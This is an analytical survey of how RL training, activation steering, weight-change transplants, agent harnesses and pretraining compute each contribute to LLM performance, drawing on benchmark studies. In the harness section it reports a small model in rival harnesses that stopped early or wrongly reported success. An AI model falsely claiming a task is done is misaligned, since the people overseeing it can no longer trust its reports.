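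Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single SAE on activations from a model before RL and at twelve points during it. This let them follow the same feature through training, whereas separate SAEs would have numbered their features differently. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they call a base model although it is instruction-tuned.

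During 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics, only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became more active mostly represented arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, new reasoning steps and the symbols that mark off formulas. Features for the objects and units in a problem became less active. The largest change near the output was more than four times the largest change in the early layers.

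The team then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering. They graded the answers strictly, requiring the correct number inside the prescribed tags, and leniently, accepting it in any format:

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
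| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The main effect of this short RL run was to put answers where the grading program checked for them, and steering reproduced that effect. According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80 per cent of RL's gain, but here the steered model did slightly better than the RL-trained one. The confidence interval for the steered model's strict accuracy runs from 13 to 27 per cent, so the two were probably about equal. Neither model clearly improved at the mathematics itself.

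After another 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate, the model's lenient accuracy was 40.8 per cent, up from 30.0 before RL, and 98.3 per cent of its answers had the tags. The earlier plateau had come from a learning rate that fell during training, not from a limit on what the model could learn.

Du and colleagues tested whether RL had made new problems solvable for another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When it always chose its most likely token, the model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before RL and right afterwards. With 64 samples per problem, the pre-RL model solved all 29 at least once. This is clear elicitation, but the problems were not very hard for the pre-RL model, which solved them in 23.5 per cent of single attempts.

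In a separate comparison, a few worked examples in the prompt could replace RL for the easy problems in GSM8K but not for the harder ones in MATH-500. On GSM8K, the examples raised the score without RL from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, almost as much as RL, which raised it to 76.0. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, while RL raised it to 61.4.

The team also found a small set of features that mattered for arithmetic. Suppressing them in the RL-trained model cut its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while suppressing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model raised accuracy by about 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the RL-trained model but faded in the original. Du and colleagues conclude that the model has to sustain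 this kind of computation as it writes, so adding a fixed direction can't replace it.

This experiment transferred the formatting to the original model, but not most of the arithmetic gain. The SAE may have missed other changes because it left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained and had learned its features only from the last token of each prompt, before the model began its answer. The suppression tests were inconclusive on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

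### Steering a base model towards reasoning

A fixed push may fail because a model needs different kinds of reasoning at different moments. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) designed a method that chooses the push as the model writes its answer. They paired base models with thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering.

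They first used an SAE to sort the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that reasoning when added to its activations. Then they ran both models on the same problem. The base model wrote the next token without steering if both models agreed on the most likely one. If they disagreed, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add, and the steered base model wrote the token.

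Four of the thinking models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Another four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with SFT on reasoning examples and then with RL. The tests were GSM8K, MATH500 and 1,000 other competition problems from the same source as MATH500.

With the four RL-trained models, steering recovered about 76 per cent of the gap between base and thinking model, averaged over the three tests. The abstract gives 11 per cent for models trained with SFT, but this average matches the published scores only if it includes QwQ-32B. The four distilled models alone average about 8 per cent. Three of the thinking models started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes their results on MATH500 easy to compare:

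| Thinking model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Thinking model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Their controls show that the choice of vector matters. With two of the RL-trained models, the full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the kind of reasoning at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 per cent, and with random vectors the base model did worse than with no steering. The program steered only 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens, so the vectors had little opportunity to supply the answers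 themselves.

But an entire thinking model decides when to steer the base model, so much of the reasoning skill may still lie in the thinking model. The experiment supports the idea that the base model can carry out the separate kinds of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the ability to direct them is small or simple.

The recovered share also fell with model size on the harder tests, MATH500 and the additional competition problems, from between 83 and 107 per cent for the two smallest RL-trained models to between 49 and 60 per cent for the two largest. The method leaves around half of the gain unexplained in the models most like those in practical use. Many developers also use SFT before RL. QwQ-32B was trained this way, and its recovered share was as low as that of the distilled models.

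The claim about distillation is less secure than the claim about RL. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could mean either that distillation created new kinds of reasoning or that the training procedure failed to find the right vectors. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that distillation replaces the old mechanisms. It located neurons that supported reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, then strengthened the same neurons in a model of the same family distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's reasoning improved, so it was probably still using them, though distillation could also have added new mechanisms.

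*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) offers similar evidence. It fitted one statistical model to the sequence of internal states in a base network and another to the sequence in its reasoning version, then tested each on the other network. The model fitted to the base network lost more accuracy when switched. One explanation is that the reasoning network keeps most of the base network's patterns and has some of its own.

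### Transplanting the change

Venhoff and colleagues had to use their thinking model alongside the base model it came from. A stricter test of modularity is to add the change that training made in one model to another model that never had this training.

Emulated fine-tuning, introduced in 2023, and proxy-tuning, introduced in 2024, do this with the models' outputs. At each position, the program calculates how tuning changed a small model's score for every possible next token, and adds that difference to a larger base model's scores:

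$$s(y) = s_{\text{large}}(y) + \big[s_{\text{small, tuned}}(y) - s_{\text{small, base}}(y)\big]$$

Here $s(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability of token $y$, up to a constant. Suppose the small model can either stop or check its work, and tuning raised its odds of checking from 1:9 to 1:1, a ninefold increase. If the large model's odds of checking were 1:4, the transplant makes them 9:4, which raises the probability of checking from 20 to 69 per cent. The large model's weights stay the same, but the program has to run all three models, and they must share a vocabulary.

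*RAST* (2025) uses this approach to transfer the effects of RL between models of different sizes. The share of the gain it recovered varied widely, and was higher when RL had changed the two models' outputs in similar directions. The transplant therefore worked best when the recipient would have learned much the same thing from its own RL. A transplant is meant to make training the recipient with RL unnecessary, but the researchers needed an RL-trained version of it to measure this similarity.

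Researchers can also add the weight changes from training to another model. If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.52 during training, they add 0.02 to the corresponding weight in the recipient. The full list of these differences is called a task vector. The recipient needs the same architecture, but afterwards it runs on its own without extra computation.

*Reasoning Vectors* (2025) tries to isolate reasoning by training two copies of a model on the same data, one with SFT and one with GRPO, and subtracting the SFT copy's weights from the GRPO copy's. This is meant to cancel out knowledge of the data, leaving a vector that can improve a compatible instruction-tuned model. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) objects that nobody had established that such a vector would transfer or combine well with other changes. Its method teaches a model new facts with SFT, then applies RL and keeps only the change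 from the RL stage. Adding this change to models that had learned other new facts made them better at answering questions about those facts.

The paper supports this by reporting that the SFT and RL changes are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they point in almost unrelated directions. But two random changes to a billion weights would also be nearly orthogonal, and such changes can still interfere when the network uses the altered weights together, so this is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem. The improvement in question answering is better evidence that the RL change could be moved in this case.

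A transplant can also go wrong by moving too much. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) considers a text model trained with RL as the donor and a model that also handles images as the recipient. Let $V$ be the recipient's weights, $B$ the donor's weights before RL and $R$ its weights afterwards. The difference between donor and recipient then has two parts:

$$R - V = (B - V) + (R - B)$$

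The difference between a recipient model and a donor trained with RL combines the difference that existed before RL with the change RL made to the donor. If a weight is 0.30 in the recipient, 0.50 in the donor before RL and 0.52 afterwards, moving the recipient halfway to the trained donor raises its weight by 0.11, with 0.10 coming from the earlier difference and only 0.01 from RL. The paper therefore moves the RL change separately and selects the dominant direction of that change in each matrix.

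A weight change learned by one model doesn't always transfer well, even to a closely related model. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) took the weight change that distillation had made in a base model and added it to versions of that model that had been further trained in other ways. In the best cases this worked as well as the paper's distillation-based alternative, but it was less successful for other models and set-ups. The paper proposes that success depends on whether distilling the recipient directly would have moved its weights in a similar direction, but treats the question as open.

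Combining several RL-trained models may be harder still. *Sparsity Curse* finds that their weight changes have little direction in common, whereas changes from SFT tend to align. Mukherjee and colleagues found that different RL runs often alter the same weights, which is compatible with this result because one run may raise a weight that another lowers.

Weight changes are hardest to move when the recipient was pretrained differently. Two networks with the same architecture can perform the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so a weight in one has no natural counterpart in the other. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) proposes filtering out the incompatible parts of a task vector using the recipient's gradients, which show how small changes to its weights would affect its performance on the new task. The need for such a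 filter counts against a strict modular split, because a laboratory that pretrains a better base model from scratch cannot simply add the weight changes from its old model.

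## What the agent harness contributes

Moving a harness to a new model is far easier than moving a change to a network's weights, since a developer can often switch models by editing one setting. Researchers can therefore keep the model fixed, change the harness and measure the difference. In these comparisons, changing the harness shifts the score by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half the maximum.

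### What software can add to a fixed model

A harness doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't give the model a new ability, but it can give one to the whole system. If we extend Li and Liu's definition from training to software, the system gains a new ability when it can do something the model couldn't do alone in any feasible number of attempts. If the model could already do it occasionally, the harness has only removed an obstacle.

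Information from the harness can give a model facts it lacks or prompt it to use what it has already learned. No model can guess last month's sales from a company's private spreadsheet, but it can easily report them once the harness opens the file. The *ReCreate* paper (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for designing harnesses automatically, describes agents that built statistical models and then judged them on their own training data. The language model could test on separate data, but did so reliably only when its instructions told it to.

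Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) collected 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers for *BankerToolBench*. When they added banking conventions and formatting guidance to the prompts, scores rose clearly. They conclude that the models lacked knowledge of the profession, though part of the gain may have come from telling the models more precisely what the graders wanted.

When the harness runs code for exact computation, it often just prevents slips in calculations the model could do itself. Suppose a model multiplies two 20-digit numbers without running code and gets each of the product's 40 digits right 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole product is right in 1.5 per cent of attempts. If the model writes a one-line program and the harness runs it, the product is right every time. No model could write out the arithmetic for a weather simulation with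 billions of steps, so running that program adds an ability to the system, although the model still has to write the program.

Memory matters once a task outgrows the model's context. The test scenarios in *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) take about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average. A harness can summarise such a history or save it in files that the model can search later. This storage adds an ability, because more reasoning can't recover a detail that is no longer in the context. On a task that fits comfortably in the context, the storage may add nothing.

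Repeated attempts with checking are harder to classify. If a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts, a program that samples 20 answers and keeps one that passes the tests will succeed 88 per cent of the time. This only selects answers the model could already give. In the earlier 40-step task, by contrast, each step has an even chance of success, and the model completes the whole task about once in a trillion attempts. If the harness can test every step and let the model retry before it moves on, the model needs two tries per step on average, or about 80 in all. The model's chance of success on each try is the same as before, but the system can now complete a task that it almost never could. By the definition above, this is a new ability. It requires no training, but it does require a reliable check for every step.

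In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) measured how much a harness's checks help small models that run on a home computer. Their harness inspects the files an agent has produced and doesn't let the agent finish if something is missing or broken. Switching off five of the six checks lowered the average score on 18 tasks by 0.152, on a scale from 0 to 1. Putting the same instructions in the prompt didn't close the gap. Wang and Huang were testing their own harness, but they had not used these tasks to design it.

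A usable interface helps a model mostly by removing obstacles. In Wang and Huang's main comparison, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 in their harness and 0.271 in the best of three rivals. Across the three rivals, 31 of the model's 54 runs scored zero, and 53 ended within two minutes, although the time limit was at least ninety minutes. The model stopped, or wrongly reported success, long before it reached the limit of what it could do.

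Larger models can fail for similarly mundane reasons. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, Hao and colleagues found that agents often wrote a repair but committed it to the repository's history before submitting it, which left the grader with an empty patch. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2 per cent.

### Running every model in every harness

A crossed design separates the effects of model and harness by running every model in every harness on the same tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, did this with three open-weight models and 642 programming tasks. One of their harnesses, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

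| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Dan and colleagues then divided up the variance in success and failure, a measure of how much individual results differ from their average. Differences between tasks explained 31.7 per cent of it, differences between models 2.65 per cent, differences between harnesses 0.29 per cent, and particular pairings of model and harness another 0.36 per cent. The remaining 65 per cent includes both chance and any tendency of a harness to help on some tasks and hurt on others. These two can't be separated because only one attempt per task was counted.

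The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with nearly the same score. Some of the differences in success had little to do with the agents' design. Pi and OpenCode gave the agents a different version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one the grader used. This crashed the grader in 13 runs, which counted as failures.

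BankerToolBench reports similar results for professional office work. Lau and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three open-source harnesses. Opus's score differed by 0.3 points between the best and worst harness, and GPT-5.2's by 2.2. GPT-5.2 took 1.8 times as long per task in the slowest harness as in the fastest.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, reached the same conclusion for scientific work. Their study, Corral, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b in two harnesses, with more than 25,000 runs in eight fields, from molecular simulation to identifying an unknown substance. A model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions in each field, accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance. The field and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1 per cent and the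 harness for 1.5 per cent.

The paper says that the "base model" determines performance, but it uses the term for models that have completed all their training after pretraining. The result is evidence that the model matters more than these two harnesses. It doesn't show how much of the model's contribution came from pretraining.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried to help the agents by inserting parts of earlier successful runs into the conversation. In routine workflows, inserting one or two good steps was enough to beat the usual result. In fields where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, the insertion helped only when it contained nearly the whole solution. They conclude that work on harnesses alone can't repair the agents' scientific reasoning. This is plausible for the two harnesses they tried, but both were simple variants of the same loop, and neither forced an agent to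 test a hypothesis before accepting it.

The evidence for large harness effects comes partly from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several facts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered his predictions before collecting data. He ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. The first harness, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and action. Another has separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress, and the third writes a complete plan before it starts. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness:

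| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace predicted that harnesses would matter less for more capable models. This held for the three Claude models at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where Opus, the most capable of them, had the largest gap of all. GPT-5.5 had a small gap at both levels, so the results don't show that harnesses matter more for more capable models either. A harness could also lower a model's score. At Level 1, Haiku answered 22.6 per cent of questions correctly with the harness that planned everything in advance, far below its best result.

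The figure of 28 points for Opus leaves out runs interrupted by a fault in the provider's software. If those runs count as failures, the figure falls to 14. Leaving them out is reasonable, since the fault had nothing to do with the design of the harness. But the fault occurred when agents fetched web pages, so the missing runs may have involved harder questions, in which case 28 is too high.

The harnesses also differed in their tools. Starace points out that ReAct gave the model a web browser to operate, while the two planning harnesses gave it a search tool and a text editor. In his statistical model, both planning harnesses gave Opus about the same advantage over ReAct, so the tools they shared may explain much of that advantage, and planning may explain less than the comparison suggests.

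### Why the shares disagree

The share of variance that each factor explains depends on which models, harnesses and tasks the researchers choose. In the invented table below, one harness is plain and the other lets the model keep notes in a file. The notes hardly matter for short tasks, but many long tasks are impossible without them.

| Success rate | Short tasks, plain | Short tasks, notes | Long tasks, plain | Long tasks, notes |
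|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 42% | 10% | 50% |
| Large model | 80% | 82% | 20% | 60% |
| Large model, next version | 82% | 84% | 22% | 62% |

When a study compares two models in two harnesses, and the harness changes both models' scores by the same number of points, the harness's share of the variance between the four averages is

$$\text{harness share} = \frac{d_H^2}{d_H^2 + d_M^2}$$

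where $d_H$ is the difference between the harnesses and $d_M$ the difference between the models. A study that compared the small model with the large one on short tasks would find differences of 2 and 40 points, and a harness share of about 0.2 per cent. If it compared the two large models instead, both differences would be 2 points and the share would be 50 per cent. The harness would be no more useful than before. On long tasks, the small and large models differ by 10 points and the harnesses by 40, which gives the harness 94 per cent.

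The real studies differ in these ways. Ríos-García and colleagues combined three very different models with two similar harnesses. Lau and colleagues gave every harness the same data sources, preinstalled software and basic prompt, which already supplied much of what a harness might add. In a programming task, the repository on disk serves as a memory with any harness, and a command line is enough to read, edit and test it. Starace's harnesses differed more, and his questions often required finding information on the web.

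The effect of a harness also depends on how much room a model has to improve. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95 per cent of tasks in every harness, so no harness could raise their scores much. Inkling had more room, and its scores differed by 7.5 points between harnesses. On the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues class as hard, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

The percentages also refer to different totals. The 0.3 per cent in SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a share of the variance in individual pass-or-fail results. Most of that variance comes from the task and from chance. Averaged over the three models, the scores in Pi and OpenCode differed by 3 points, which many developers would care about. Even if one harness solved 36 per cent of tasks and another 64, the choice between them would explain only about 8 per cent of the variance in individual results.

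Across the nine average scores, leaving out variation from tasks and chance, the model accounts for about 80 per cent of the variance, the harness for 9 per cent and the pairing of the two for 11 per cent. The 1.5 per cent in Corral is instead a share of the variance that the researchers' statistical model could explain. None of these numbers is wrong, but a difference in points on a stated set of tasks is easier to compare between studies.

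### What a gap between two harnesses can mean

Even a large difference in score between two harnesses doesn't show whether the better one added an ability or removed an obstacle. Suppose a model plays a set of puzzle games whose rules it has to discover by trial and error. In a plain harness, which drops the oldest moves once the prompt is full, the model solves 60 per cent of the games. In a second harness, designed by the model's maker to keep a summary of all the moves, it solves 95 per cent.

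The summary contains only what has already happened in the game, so the model must have been capable of most of the reasoning the puzzles need. The second harness removed an obstacle if the model sometimes solved the puzzle in the plain harness, but added an ability if the puzzle required the model to remember more than the plain harness let it keep. The two average scores don't show which happened, but many repeated attempts at the failed puzzles in the plain harness could.

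The gap also doesn't show whether the second harness is better for models in general or only for its maker's model. To find out, a researcher would have to run other companies' models in it.

### Models and harnesses that suit each other

AgencyBench includes a comparison of this kind. Li and colleagues ran six models on ten of their scenarios, once in their own harness and once each in the agent software published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The scores are percentages:

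| Model | Li and colleagues' harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's harness. Li and colleagues infer that Anthropic trained the model and designed the harness to work together. This is fairly likely, since developers often run RL inside a harness, but the scores are not direct evidence of it. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's harness, which could easily be due to chance on ten scenarios.

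Anthropic's harness might also just be better. It had the highest average, and two models from other companies, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, gained 8.6 and 10.6 points in it. But GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking did worse in it than in Li and colleagues' harness. Li and colleagues suggest that the makers of MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 may have trained them for Anthropic's way of working, or that the harness's prompts suit models that follow instructions in a certain way.

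Differences between models account for 58 per cent of the variance among these 18 scores, differences between harnesses for 13 per cent, and particular pairings of model and harness for 29 per cent. The 29 per cent includes chance, which must be considerable with so few scenarios, and much of the 29 per cent comes from Opus alone. Even so, a ranking of these models would depend on the harness. GPT-5.2 leads Opus by almost 7 points in Li and colleagues' harness and trails it by almost 18 in Anthropic's.

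A model doesn't always do best in its maker's harness. Guo and colleagues collected public results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code, its lowest result, and 76.4 per cent in Meta-Harness, a system that automatically searches for good harness settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4 per cent in Google's Gemini CLI, also its lowest result, and 80.2 per cent in a harness called TongAgents. GPT-5, however, did get its best result in its maker's harness, OpenAI's Codex CLI.

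The model makers build their harnesses for many kinds of work, while a team entering a leaderboard can tune its harness to the benchmark. That tuning may have outweighed any benefit from a familiar harness. A clean test of coupling would train two copies of the same model, each in a different harness, then run each copy in both. If each copy did better in the harness it was trained in, the difference could not be due to one harness being better overall or better suited to the tasks.

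### Do models absorb the work of harnesses?

A model can learn to do some of what a harness previously did for it. Suppose a harness forces an agent to run the tests after every change. If the developer records many sessions and trains the next model on the successful ones, that model may run the tests without being told, making that part of the harness unnecessary. Singhal and colleagues' mid-training on agent sessions, described earlier, is one example of such training. Guo and colleagues see this as a general trend, in which planning, tool use, checking and error recovery increasingly move into the model's weights.

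Lau and colleagues used RL inside the OpenHands harness to train Qwen 3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters, which they call base models. On 20 banking tasks held back from training, the smaller model's score rose from 0.01 to 0.13 out of a maximum of 1. The trained models called tools more often, although the reward depended only on the finished documents. Their scores remained very low, but they had evidently learned to use the harness more.

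If models absorb what harnesses do, the choice of harness should matter less in later generations. Guo and colleagues' collection of scores on SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened version of SWE-bench, seems at first to show this:

| Model | Harnesses | Lowest score | Highest score | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
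| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |

The trend is uncertain. According to the survey, its entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet refer to the October 2024 version where a version is specified, but the entry with the lowest score is dated June 2024 and must have used an earlier one. Without that entry, the model's range falls from 20.0 points to 4.6, and the ranges no longer shrink steadily. Each model also ran in a different selection of harnesses, and Guo and colleagues warn that reasoning settings and numbers of attempts varied between reports.

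A comparison with one simple harness is more informative. Mini-SWE-agent, the command-line harness that Dan and colleagues also used, has roughly 100 lines of code and leaves nearly all the organisation to the model. It scored 10.4 points below the best open-source harness in the survey with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 points below with Claude Sonnet 4, and only 0.8 points below with Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was using extended thinking, which allows longer reasoning. At a medium setting it would have been 3.2 points behind, so the gap would still have narrowed with each model.

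Older models seem to have needed more direction. GPT-4o scored 23.2 per cent in SWE-agent, which let it choose its own actions, and 38.8 per cent in Agentless, which took it through fixed steps of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. Later models apparently do much of this unprompted. Across harnesses in Dan and colleagues' runs, GLM-5.3 spent between 30 and 58 per cent of its time testing, building and checking code, and Inkling spent between 42 and 51 per cent of its time reading and searching. These habits therefore came largely from the models rather than the harnesses. For all three models, testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving a task.

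Data contamination, like absorption, could explain why harnesses now matter less on SWE-bench Verified. Dan and colleagues note that the benchmark's older problems may have entered the models' training data, and a model that has memorized a repair needs little help from its harness.

Wang and Huang's comparison of small and larger models also fits absorption. Across the four models they tested, with 2 to 35 billion parameters, their harness led its best rival by an average of 0.255. The lead was at least 0.55 for the smallest model, so it averaged no more than about 0.16 for the other three. Much of what their harness provides is control over when to stop and what to check, and the larger models evidently needed less of it.

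The choice of harness still makes a large difference to recent models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores varied across harnesses by 13.7 points for GPT-5.3 Codex, 18.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the 20 models with results from at least three harnesses, the median range was 13.6 points. These are leaderboard entries and not a controlled experiment, but they strongly suggest that good models still need good harnesses.

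Harnesses can still have large effects even as models absorb some of their functions, because harnesses improve too. Once a model tests its own work, developers can drop the code that forced it to, and turn to longer tasks where it still loses track of what it has done. The gap between a plain harness and the best one may then shrink on old benchmarks but be large on new ones. This would also explain why Starace found a gap of 3 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on easy questions and 28 on harder ones.

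Training can't replace some functions of a harness. It can teach a model when to look something up, but not the contents of a spreadsheet that someone will create next week. A model can learn to write a simulation, but a computer still has to run it. It can learn to keep useful notes, but once they no longer fit in its context, the harness has to store them.

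## Whether the stages are separate at all

Nearly all the systems described so far were pretrained on human text, then trained further, then given a harness. One objection to the whole debate is that developers chose this order and intelligence doesn't require it. Developers could move most of their computing budget from one stage to another, feed the products of RL back into next-token training, or start RL before pretraining has finished. Pretraining's share of the credit would then depend partly on how someone divided the stages. A machine might also learn from rewards alone, as some game-playing programs have, and the base model would then be only a convenient shortcut.

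### Compute spent on each stage

Frontier laboratories rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop in compute to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations of pretraining to continue that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

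The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that, including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports 20 times as much RL as for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and says that further training took more compute than pretraining the base model. The next two versions, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that a Cursor vice president put the base model's share of Composer 2's compute at about a quarter. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85 per cent of that model's compute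 went into "additional training and RL".

Cursor did about 3 times as much training for Composer 2 as went into Kimi K2.5, and 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5. Between these versions, the score rose from 61.7 to 69.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 52.2 to 63.2 on the harder tasks in Cursor's own benchmark. Both models started from the same checkpoint, so a better base can't explain the improvement. RL may not explain all of it either, because Cursor's additional training also includes next-token training on code.

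In Olmo 3 the proportions were almost the reverse, with the base stages taking about 84 per cent of the training time. Much of the difference arises because the Olmo team had to train its own base model, while Cursor could download one and spend its whole budget on later stages. Cursor has since begun to train a model from scratch, with ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*. It had good reason to want a better base, since Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss improved later RL results.

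### Ord's argument that RL is inefficient

Large spending on RL doesn't mean the model learns a lot from it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's analysis of RL's inefficiency, compares how much information each method can provide for the same amount of computation. He assumes a pass-or-fail reward, and so at most one bit per attempt:

| Training | Tokens the model processes per piece of feedback | Information per token |
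|---|---|---|
| Most of pretraining | 1 | About 3 bits |
| RL on long chains of thought | More than 10,000 | Less than 0.0001 bits |
| RL on tasks that take a person over an hour | About 1 million | Less than 0.000001 bits |

The second row is based on DeepSeek-R1, whose versions used about 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a competition problem. The third is a guess based on an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 used about 16 million tokens per task, counting text it read and wrote. Ord concludes that RL at the frontier provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same compute, and that the ratio will get worse as tasks get longer.

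He cautions that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn less. He also notes that scores for partial success could provide more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful to know, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Ord suggests that RL works so well anyway because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. DeepMind's early RL programs reached superhuman play at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. By contrast, people kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that their developers hadn't known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL's share grows, with progress concentrated in the areas that labs choose to train. This prediction is a better test of his argument than the millionfold ratio,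 because it concerns what models can do rather than how many bits they receive.

### What developers' spending reveals

A common reply is that developers would not spend so much on RL if it were that inefficient. A sensible laboratory moves compute to whichever stage improves the model more, until an extra unit of compute would help equally in either. If RL takes a large part of the budget, its marginal returns must be comparable to pretraining's.

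The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns the last unit of compute and not the total. In an invented example, a laboratory has six units to divide, and each further unit in a stage adds fewer points to a benchmark score:

| Unit of compute | Points from pretraining | Points from RL |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 9 |
| Second | 10 | 6 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2 | 3 |

The best choice is three units of compute for each stage. RL then uses half the compute and adds 19 of the 73 points. If the first unit of pretraining added 400 points instead of 40, the best division would still be even, but RL's share of the points would fall from 26 per cent to 4 per cent. The even split shows only that the third unit adds the same number of points in both stages.

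Ord's ratio is therefore compatible with heavy spending on RL. Pretraining may have provided far more information in total, yet the next dollar spent on it may bring little improvement. For example, if the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute, ten times the compute removes only about 11 per cent of it. RL can also concentrate on skills that customers pay for, while a web corpus covers much that they don't need.

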